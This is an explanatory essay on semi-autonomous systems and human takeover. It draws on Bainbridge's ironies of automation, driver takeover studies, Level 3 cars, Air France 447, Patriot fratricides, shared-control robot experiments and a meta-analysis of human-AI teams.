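| Chance that a needed handover succeeds (p) | Situations lost (L) | Total handled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 90 |
| 75% | 3 | 82 |
| 50% | 3 | 77 |
| 15% | 3 | 70 |
| 10% | 3 | 69 |
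| 75% | 18 | 67 |

A needless handover does not always lose the situation, because in the 40 situations that both can handle, the operator may do what the robot would have done, perhaps more slowly. The main danger is in the 30 that only the robot can handle. If the robot needlessly hands over in one in ten of those and the operator then fails, it loses three. Confusing handovers could also cause failures among the 40, and L would have to include those.

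The example so far compares semi-autonomy with full autonomy, because the machine's 70 situations include some that it solves by making new plans. An automated robot with fixed rules might handle only 40, of which the operator could also handle 20. She alone could handle another 40, and the same handovers would raise the total from 40 to 40 + 30 − 3 = 67. Semi-autonomy has a larger advantage over automation than over full autonomy because the automated robot leaves more situations that only she can handle.

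The advantage of partial human control can disappear when the machine can handle almost everything the operator can. Suppose engineers improve the robot until it handles 88 situations, including all but two of the operator's 60. Needed handovers can now gain at most two situations. If needless ones still lose three, the robot does better alone.

Overlap would also produce the pattern SAS-085 found with its two well-chosen approaches. Suppose the original robot and operator can together handle 90 of 100 situations, and they can call on a neighbour who can handle 50, but only two of the ten that neither of them can handle. Adding the neighbour raises the total to 92 if switching is perfect, but if it is imperfect, the extra handovers could easily cause more than two failures.

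Two of the simplifications can favour either the operator or the machine, depending on the case. The first is that all situations are equally likely, which is why counting them makes sense here. If each of the three lost situations occurred five times as often as each of the 15 gained, the gains and losses would cancel out. The second is that all failures are equally bad. A needless handover that sinks the robot in a stream is far worse than a late delivery, because the robot can't deliver anything the next day.

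The formula also assumes that the robot and operator take turns. It therefore leaves out synergy, which could raise the ceiling above 90, and conflicting commands, which could lower the total. Measuring these effects, as well as p and L, requires trials that compare mixed control with a person or a machine alone.

### How automation can restrict agility

Adding automation can also reduce the number of situations that a system can handle. Alberts warns that automation constrains commanders and their systems, and that these constraints may sometimes impede agility and so endanger the mission. Commanders have not always recognised this risk, because automating a task can look like a pure gain, and often is one, since it frees people's attention for other decisions.

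An automatic response can cause trouble when it removes an option that somebody needs. A farm robot might have a rule that stops the wheels whenever its sensors detect an obstacle. Tall grass across the track could trigger the rule, and an operator who cannot override it would be unable to drive through, even though she can see that the grass is harmless. Alberts notes that people have traditionally assumed that software built into networks follows fixed rules and cannot be overridden during use, and calls for re-examining that assumption.

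Alberts's main example of automation that a modern force cannot do without is partly automatic cyber defence. However, both attacks and defences can restrict what a system can do. For instance, a defence that cuts off a suspicious radio connection might also cut off the operator who was about to take control.

An override also burdens the operator, who must monitor the machine closely enough to know when to use it. This takes information, a working connection, training and practice. Alberts expects that operators will often have more to monitor as machines become more autonomous.

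In the example of the 100 situations, suppose the rule about obstacles blocks the operator in eight of the 20 situations that only she could have handled. Perfect switching would then cover 82 situations instead of 90. If handovers succeed three times out of four and three situations are lost, the rule lowers the total from 82 to 76. The robot would still handle 70 by itself, so testing it without the operator would not reveal the problem with the rule.

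## The case that semi-autonomy fails when people must take over

In the example of the 100 situations, adding an operator helped only if enough handovers succeeded. Critics of semi-autonomy argue that many will fail, partly because of automation itself. Once a machine does the routine work, its operator gets little practice and has little reason to watch, but she must still take over in the cases it can't handle.

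### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper, is the classic statement of the argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove her from the process. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so she keeps the remaining tasks, which nobody has designed as a job. She usually has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call somebody who can.

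Taking over requires manual skills that fade without use. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. If the readings start to swing after she takes over, she will also struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her correction. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

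She also needs to know how the plant behaves, and people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what is going on. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

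People also have trouble monitoring an automated system. Vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make the operator write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

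A later experiment supports part of this. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally did, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. So the loss of knowledge that worried Bainbridge may be a more serious problem than the loss of manual skill, at least for people who learned to fly manually first.

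The argument is weaker for systems whose operators take over often. A farm operator who moves the robot's arm every morning stays in practice. Bainbridge made the same point about plants with frequent alarms, where operators get plenty of experience in a normal day. Operators who take over perhaps once a year are most at risk of failing, and they become more common as machines improve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

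This changes the result in the example of the 100 situations, where the robot handled 70 alone and 82 with the operator's help, after losing three to needless handovers. Suppose engineers improve the robot so that it handles 85 alone and leaves only five for the operator. If she now takes over so seldom that only 40% of needed handovers succeed, her help adds two. Needless handovers still lose three, so the total is 84, one fewer than the robot would handle alone.

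### How long drivers take

Most measurements of how quickly people take over come from cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages from individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, when the car alerted them by sound or vibration rather than only visually, and when they had already been through a takeover in the experiment.

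At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 78 metres in the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. That figure is an average of averages, so it doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and a carmaker has to plan for them too. Most of the experiments also took place in simulators, with volunteers who knew researchers were studying them.

A driver who has touched the brake or the wheel may not yet understand what is happening on the road. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) cites a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another study, by the US road safety agency NHTSA, some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car at 65 miles per hour travels almost 500 metres in that time.

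### Why Google gave up on sharing the driving

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, explained in 2015 why it had stopped working on cars that share the driving with a person. In the autumn of 2012, Google lent its automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

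The volunteers liked the cars. One woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook after work. But the volunteers broke their promise to pay attention. One man turned round while the car was going 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

The team considered features that would keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that would drive the whole journey without human intervention. Its second reason was that such cars could carry people who cannot drive.

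This evidence is suggestive but thin. The account omits the number of volunteers and how often their attention lapsed, and it comes from a company explaining its own strategy three years later. Still, the volunteers looked away even though they had been warned and their employer was filming them, which gave them stronger reasons to pay attention than most car buyers have.

The decision to skip partial automation has since led to working driverless taxis, although their operators still employ remote helpers. This is evidence that a developer can do without a driver on standby, but not that a good system for shared driving was impossible.

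### Cars that let drivers look away

A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but may ask the driver to take over, so it depends directly on the handover. In late 2026, the carmakers that pioneered these cars are retreating from them.

Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. It worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic, and later at up to 95 km/h. In the United States, it was available only in California and Nevada and required daylight, clear weather and speeds below 40 miles per hour. The subscription cost $2,500 a year, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes left the system out of this year's updated S-Class. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports that BMW sold a similar system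 from 2024 until mid-2026, for use on approved stretches of German motorway at up to 60 km/h. Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025.

Carmakers' next steps are less clear. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, where nobody has to be ready to take over. But Auto.cz reports that Mercedes managers said in June and October that they had not given up on Level 3, and that a version that would work at up to 130 km/h is planned. General Motors aims to sell an eyes-off system in 2028, and an analyst quoted in Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026) expects a group of companies to try for highway speeds at around the same time.

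S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes the retreat from level 3 to high costs, weak demand, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system is driving. A buyer paid €6,000–7,000 for a system that worked mainly in slow motorway traffic. Critics of semi-autonomy could easily read too much into the retreat, since none of this shows that drivers failed to take over when asked.

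The handover does explain part of the cost, though. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop safely, even if a component has just failed. Mercedes therefore duplicated the steering, the brakes, the power supply and some of the sensors. The handover may also explain some of the low speed limits. In the ten seconds a driver might need to take over, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

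The same companies are selling more capable Level 2 systems in place of Level 3. These can steer through cities and change lanes but require the driver to watch the road throughout. Tesla's system also requires this, including the upgrade it announced for China on December 4, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*. The industry has therefore moved towards the arrangement that Google's volunteers handled so badly. The main difference is that European rules for these systems now require the car to monitor the driver constantly. It is unclear whether monitoring keeps drivers alert enough to notice a rare mistake, which is the same question Bainbridge raised about operators who copy down numbers.

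### More help in routine work, less success after a failure

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve performance in ordinary work but worsen it when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for this pattern in 18 experiments. They ranked a system as more automated if it handled later stages of a task, such as choosing and carrying out actions, or handled a stage more completely.

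The results matched both parts of the prediction. With a higher degree of automation, routine performance clearly improved and people's workload usually fell. But when the automation failed, people performed worse and were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

In the four-function model, this boundary lies between analysis and decision. A farm robot that finds the fallen tree and marks it on a map leaves the operator to work out what to do. If the robot also picks the route, she can approve it without thinking about the tree, and is less prepared if the route turns out to be flooded. The finding supports Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's advice to be cautious about automating risky decisions.

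*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged how far this result extends. Jamieson and Skraaning studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. A real control room might differ from a laboratory task because professionals know the process well, work in crews, and have many displays besides those of the automation. A student who learned a task an hour ago has little else to rely on when the automation stops working.

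Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment had not properly tested their claim. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. An operator may cope well when a pump breaks and the automation responds correctly, but badly when the automation does the wrong thing. Only the second case tests whether she has come to depend on the automation.

Experiments therefore support the trade-off well as a tendency, but it is not a law. An engineer can't use it to predict how often a particular crew will fail, and it gives no reason to think that experienced people with good information must do badly.

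### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight second by second in its final report of July 2012.

At about 2 a.m., over the Atlantic, the captain went to rest. He left two co-pilots in the cockpit without formally naming either as his deputy. The one at the controls had 2,936 flying hours and the other had 6,547. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, in slight turbulence.

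At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic control of engine thrust did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell abruptly from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

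The aircraft began to roll to the right. The pilot flying took the controls, pushed the stick from side to side to level the wings, and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague called out that they had lost the airspeed readings. He was right, but neither of them called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which would have given them the pitch and thrust to set.

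The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The second pilot noticed and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. At 2:10:51, a stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and raised the nose again.

At 2:11:37, the second pilot took control, and the first took it back almost immediately. Neither announced that he was doing so.

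The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. Within seconds of his return the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without a valid reading there was no warning. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

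The recordings end at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Nobody survived.

The original fault was small. None of the speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute, and the engines worked throughout. The aircraft would have stayed close to level flight even in the new control mode if nobody had touched the pitch, so the crew mainly had to correct the roll gently. BEA concluded that the second pilot's requests, though imprecise, would have been enough to manage the situation in the short term. Instead, in less than a minute, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

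Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The captain, who had the most experience, walked in without having seen what led to the stall, and the others were too confused to explain it.

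But the crew's lack of practice was only one of the causes, and better instruments might have saved them even with the same lack of practice. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of guiding bars on the display, kept disappearing and returning, and may have prompted the pilot at the controls to raise the nose. The cockpit also did not display the angle of attack, which would have revealed the stall.

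The accident also does not show how often such handovers fail. Investigators knew of earlier flights where airspeed readings had failed in the cruise. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure, yet the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. These outcomes had reassured the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities that pilots could manage the problem, so they underestimated how badly a handover could go wrong.

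On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court did not rule out pilot errors, but found that the companies had not sufficiently prepared the crew for such a complex failure. It held Airbus responsible for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for failing to provide training. dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal.

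### A person at the controls of Patriot

The Air France pilots at least knew that they were in control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot air defence system, whose crew could watch and give orders without controlling the outcome. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only with an operator's permission, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it is considerably more likely to misidentify a target, and its rules handled ambiguous cases poorly.

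When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of the response, so crews switched to automatic. The Army gained great confidence in the mode, then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but it had little effect.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone readied it.

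The check failed in the second incident. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them. But the units under the director's command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

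A person made the decision that released the missile, but he thought he was deciding something else. The rules also required "positive human control", a term that nobody had clearly defined. Hawley says that in practice it could mean little more than having somebody sitting at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever is written in the manual.

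An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The general who asked for the later investigation described the crews' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

Patriot is better evidence against relying on a human veto than against semi-autonomy in general. Both aircraft were lost in automatic mode, and Hawley's early work had favoured semi-automatic mode against aircraft. Hawley doesn't want people involved in every shot either, because a crew that insisted on checking each missile could be overwhelmed when many attack at once. The case also comes from one insider, who had given the warning that the Army ignored. But it shows why counting the people in the loop is a poor way to measure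 control. The tactical director's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode but was fatal in automatic mode, and the design made it easy to forget which mode was in use.

### What the defenders reply

Defenders of semi-autonomy accept that badly designed handovers fail. They propose four remedies, for which the evidence is uneven: better displays, more practice, longer warnings and machines that can wait.

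Better displays and alerts help people respond sooner. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over faster with sound and vibration than with a visual signal alone or no signal. There is less evidence that alerts help drivers understand what is happening, and adding more does not always help. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. When the Air France captain returned to the cockpit, two alarms were alternating and two colleagues were shouting.

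Bainbridge also pointed out that operators won't watch a screen showing the correct range for every reading if the automation almost never fails, and that a computer able to work out the correct range could do the checking itself. A more promising proposal is to make failures obvious. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted the controller to report unusual compensation early. For example, a farm robot that keeps steering left to offset a soft tyre could alert its operator before the tyre comes off. For a similar reason, BEA asked regulators after the Air France crash to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, which would have identified the stall more directly than any other instrument.

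Practice works when the event resembles the exercise. Drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment did so faster the next time. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for the unexpected has to teach general strategies. Familiar exercises also leave out the shock of an unexpected fault. Both Air France co-pilots had done a simulator session on unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident, but they still did not recognise the problem when it came without warning.

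The Army's experience with Patriot supports the same conclusion. After 2003, the Army changed its procedures and added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training. But according to Hawley, similar mistakes continued in operational tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Hawley recommends training on difficult, varied cases instead of drills. The Army had not fully adopted that approach by 2017, so its results are weak evidence of whether the approach would work.

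Drivers take over better when they get more warning, at least over short periods. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back Into the Loop?*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice. Those given five seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was rushed rather than that the handover went well.

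This remedy works only when the machine can detect the problem in advance. A car can warn its driver minutes before it reaches the end of the roads it has mapped, and a farm robot can call its operator when it first detects the tree. The Air France autopilot could not warn its pilots in advance because the speed readings failed suddenly. Unexpected events often happen this way, so longer warnings are most useful for the handovers that were easiest to plan.

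Machines that can wait have the best record, because they don't require people to be quick. The experts who located the Perseverance rover after it stopped didn't need fast reactions or any memory of the drive. If a farm robot can stand safely on dry ground, its operator has time to look around through its cameras, check the map and phone a neighbour before she touches the joystick.

Waiting does not help an operator who still misjudges the situation after half an hour's thought, and a delivery may not have time for it. In a car, waiting requires the duplicated brakes and steering that made Level 3 so expensive, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is not safe. An aircraft cannot wait. Bainbridge suggested that operators could sometimes gain time with manual responses they had practised often in a realistic simulator, but only if the failure was not too fast. For failures that take only a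 few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. Bainbridge added that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

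## Experiments that compare mixed control with human or machine alone

Better displays and more time can make handovers safer, but they don't guarantee that an operator and a machine will do better together than either would alone. To find out, researchers need to compare the operator alone, the machine alone, and the two together in the same experiment.

Mixed control should beat both the human alone and the machine alone. Suppose the farm operator can deliver the crates on 60% of difficult mornings, the robot on 80%, and the pair on 75%. The pair does better than the 70% they would average by tossing a coin each morning to decide who drives, but worse than the robot alone. A researcher who left out the robot-only arm would report a success because the pair also beats the unaided operator.

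*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a combination that outperforms the human alone, and "human-AI synergy" for one that outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is a sensible goal where law or ethics rules out full automation. Where full automation is allowed, people could instead use whichever of the two performs better alone. This definition of synergy is looser than Goodrich and colleagues', because a combination can outperform both the human and the AI by switching between them well, without doing anything new.

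### Switching control in a maze

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back. They used data from 23 participants, each of whom tried three modes in varying order. In one, participants steered by joystick. In another, which the experimenters called autonomy, they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there. In the third, they could switch between the two at any time.

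The experimenters hindered the robot and the participant in turn. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made it worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another, they gave the participant a task that took priority over driving. Each of ten cards showed two objects, and the participant had to say whether they were the same shape seen from different angles.

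| Control mode | Average time (seconds) | Average collisions | Score (time plus 10 seconds per collision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 | 2.43 | 453.9 |
| Robot drives to chosen points | 483.9 | 0.61 | 490.0 |
| Participant switches between them | 413.6 | 0.57 | 419.2 |

Lower scores are better, and switching scored about 35 seconds (8%) lower than the joystick, the better of the two single modes. The difference was statistically significant. Switching was slightly faster than the joystick and caused as few collisions as the robot's own driving. Most joystick collisions happened while participants were trying to drive and answer the cards at once.

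This is good evidence that trained people can switch control well, but the experiment had no true machine-only arm, because a person still chose the robot's destinations in the "autonomy" mode and could briefly use the joystick if the robot got stuck. The design also favoured switching, because each disturbance affected either the person or the robot and left the other able to cope. The disturbances were also familiar to participants, who all had to complete a training course that included both.

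Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, added a program that could also switch control. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed expected under an ideal planner, and changed who was driving if the robot stayed too slow. An early version switched far too often. The final version did not switch while the robot was reversing, because they assumed that whoever was driving was trying to get it out of trouble.

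Sixteen of the earlier participants returned to the same maze after seven months. Their average score was 378 when both they and the program could switch, and 400 when only the program could. On their first visit, when only they could switch, it had been 425, so practice may explain part of the improvement. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) supports this explanation, as it found that people improved with practice and that the two kinds of switching performed equally well in a pure navigation task.

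Chiou and colleagues then tested a real robot in a university building, where 12 volunteers searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed the entrance to one office, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one room. Lower scores were better. When the volunteers could switch control, they averaged 329, significantly better than their average of 369 with the joystick alone. When the program could switch too, the average was 350, which was not significantly different from either.

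The program may have done worse here because it misread what people were doing. Some volunteers moved closer to a sign to read it, or struggled to get past the box. The program treated both as poor driving and took control away. Volunteers also tended to take longer in runs where the program switched more often, although a difficult run could have caused both the delay and the switching. The trial didn't test the robot by itself, so it can't show whether the robot would have done better that way.

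### Sliding autonomy on an assembly job

Sellner, Heger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University included a machine-only condition in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006). Three robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot watched through cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a third robot inserted the beams. The connectors stood on wheels, so they could roll away if the crane didn't hold them, roughly as if they were floating in space.

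The experimenters compared four modes over 120 runs, counting each beam as one run. The robots worked alone in 24 runs. Each of two operators did 12 runs entirely by hand, 16 in which they helped only when the robots asked, and 20 in which they could step in at any time. The experimenters call the two mixed modes "sliding autonomy".

Working alone, the robots succeeded in 75% of runs and took about 7.3 minutes per beam. Under manual control, the success rate averaged 96%, but successful runs took about 12 minutes with one operator and 15 with the other. The mixed modes were about as fast as the robots alone. Their success rates generally fell between the two extremes and were higher when the operator could step in at any time. For one operator, helping only on request was no more reliable than leaving the robots alone.

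Manual control was therefore the most reliable, and the mixed modes were not clearly faster than the robots alone. *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005) had described the aim as combining the reliability of manual control with the efficiency of autonomy. *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (Heger and Singh, 2006) likewise found efficiency "approaching" that of the robots alone and reliability near that of manual control.

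A compromise can still be the best choice if both speed and reliability matter. Suppose a mixed run takes 460 seconds and succeeds 85% of the time, which is a made-up but plausible figure. If each failure costs a fixed number of extra seconds, the average cost of a beam is the time for a run plus the chance of failure multiplied by that penalty:

| Penalty for a failure (seconds) | Robots alone | Mixed | Manual | Best |
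|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 463 | 475 | 824 | Robots alone |
| 1,000 | 688 | 610 | 860 | Mixed |
| 5,000 | 1,688 | 1,210 | 1,020 | Manual |

Whether mixed control outperforms a human or machine alone can depend on how the experimenter scores failure. A dropped beam might delay work by a few minutes in a workshop but end a mission in orbit.

The evidence is limited because both operators were members of the project. The experimenters had wanted to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices were still three times slower than the experts. The failures were real, such as a beam jamming at an angle or a camera losing sight of a marker, but they were the usual problems of a system the operators knew well. The experimenters did not stage any event outside the operators' experience.

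### Blending two commands

In these trials, each action had one controller at a time. Shared control can instead blend the commands of person and machine:

command = a × (machine's command) + (1 − a) × (person's command)

The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the machine adds nothing, to 1, where the person's command has no effect. Chiou and colleagues compare their switching method with this formula, which they take from Dragan and Srinivasa. Switching uses only 0 or 1, while blending can use any value in between. In many designs, *a* increases with the machine's confidence in its estimate of the person's goal.

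Suppose the farm operator wants to move the robot's gripper to a branch straight ahead. Her hand is unsteady, so her joystick command is 10 centimetres per second forwards and 2 to the right. The machine has guessed the correct branch, and its command is 10 forwards and none sideways. If a is 0.5, the sideways speed is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

The blend halves her error, and the gripper still moves forwards at full speed.

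Now suppose the machine wrongly guesses that she wants another branch, further to the left. Its command is 8 forwards and 6 to the left, while she steers straight ahead at 10. If a is 0.25, the gripper drifts left at 1.5 centimetres per second. If a is 0.75, it drifts left at 4.5. To keep it straight, she has to push the joystick to the right at a speed x that cancels the machine's pull:

(1 − a) × x = a × 6, so x = 6a / (1 − a)

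She needs 2 centimetres per second when a is 0.25, but 18 when it is 0.75. If the joystick allows at most 10 centimetres per second sideways, she cannot keep the gripper straight when a is above 0.625. Limiting a to 0.6 would leave her just enough control to correct the mistake.

A wrong guess can also reinforce itself. If the machine infers her goal from the gripper's position, the drift to the left looks like further evidence for the left-hand branch, and *a* rises. Inferring the goal from her joystick is safer, because pushing hard to the right then counts against the guess. Ong, Seet and Sim treat resolving such conflicts during the task as a main research problem in *Developing a Framework for Semi-Autonomous Control*.

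Blending the operator's and machine's commands can fail even when both have the right goal. If the operator steers left around a post and the machine steers right, an equal blend drives the robot straight into the post. Switching avoids this problem because the robot follows one complete plan at a time.

### An AI copilot for a brain-computer interface

Blending and other kinds of shared control can be especially useful when a person's commands are hard to read. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system that lets a user move a cursor or a robotic arm. The system reads brain signals from outside the skull, and an AI "copilot" infers what the user is trying to do.

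Four people, one of them paralysed, tested a brain–computer interface with and without an AI copilot. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the copilot improved the paralysed participant's performance almost fourfold in tasks such as moving a cursor. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives results for using a robotic arm to pick up a block and put it on a target. The paralysed participant failed all 32 attempts without the copilot and succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. The other three together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it.

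These are large gains over the unaided person, but the group was small and selected. The researchers had tried the system for a day with two more paralysed people, but did not continue because these participants' brain signals did not change enough when they attempted the chosen leg movements.

The machine's performance alone is harder to estimate, because only the person knows which block to move. With four blocks and four targets, a machine choosing at random would find the right pair about once in 16 attempts. If somebody typed in the right pair, an ordinary factory robot could probably succeed nearly every time. The person mainly contributes the goal here, so a fair machine-only condition would have to specify how the machine learns it.

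The copilot could also make mistakes, and in one run of a longer task the arm picked up the wrong block. The blocks and targets started each attempt in the same places, so the trials did not test whether the person and copilot could handle an unfamiliar scene.

Users may also want control for its own sake. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control by brain signals, but that users preferred more control. Combining human and machine control may therefore still suit the user even when it performs worse than the machine alone.

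### What hundreds of comparisons found

Few robot experiments measure the person alone, the robot alone and the two together, but many experiments make this comparison for people who use AI to make decisions or produce text and images. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 of these AI experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the human or machine alone, whichever was better. The 95% confidence interval for that shortfall ran from 0.07 to 0.39, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

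The results varied widely with whether the person or the AI was better alone, and with the type of task. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. They did 0.19 better on creation tasks, such as writing text, but only 34 results covered these, and the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

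Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest a reason. Participants saw the AI's answer and then gave their own.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures allow a rough check. If the person and the AI make mistakes independently, choosing the right answer whenever either of them has it would score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Participants achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The review result fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who have to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

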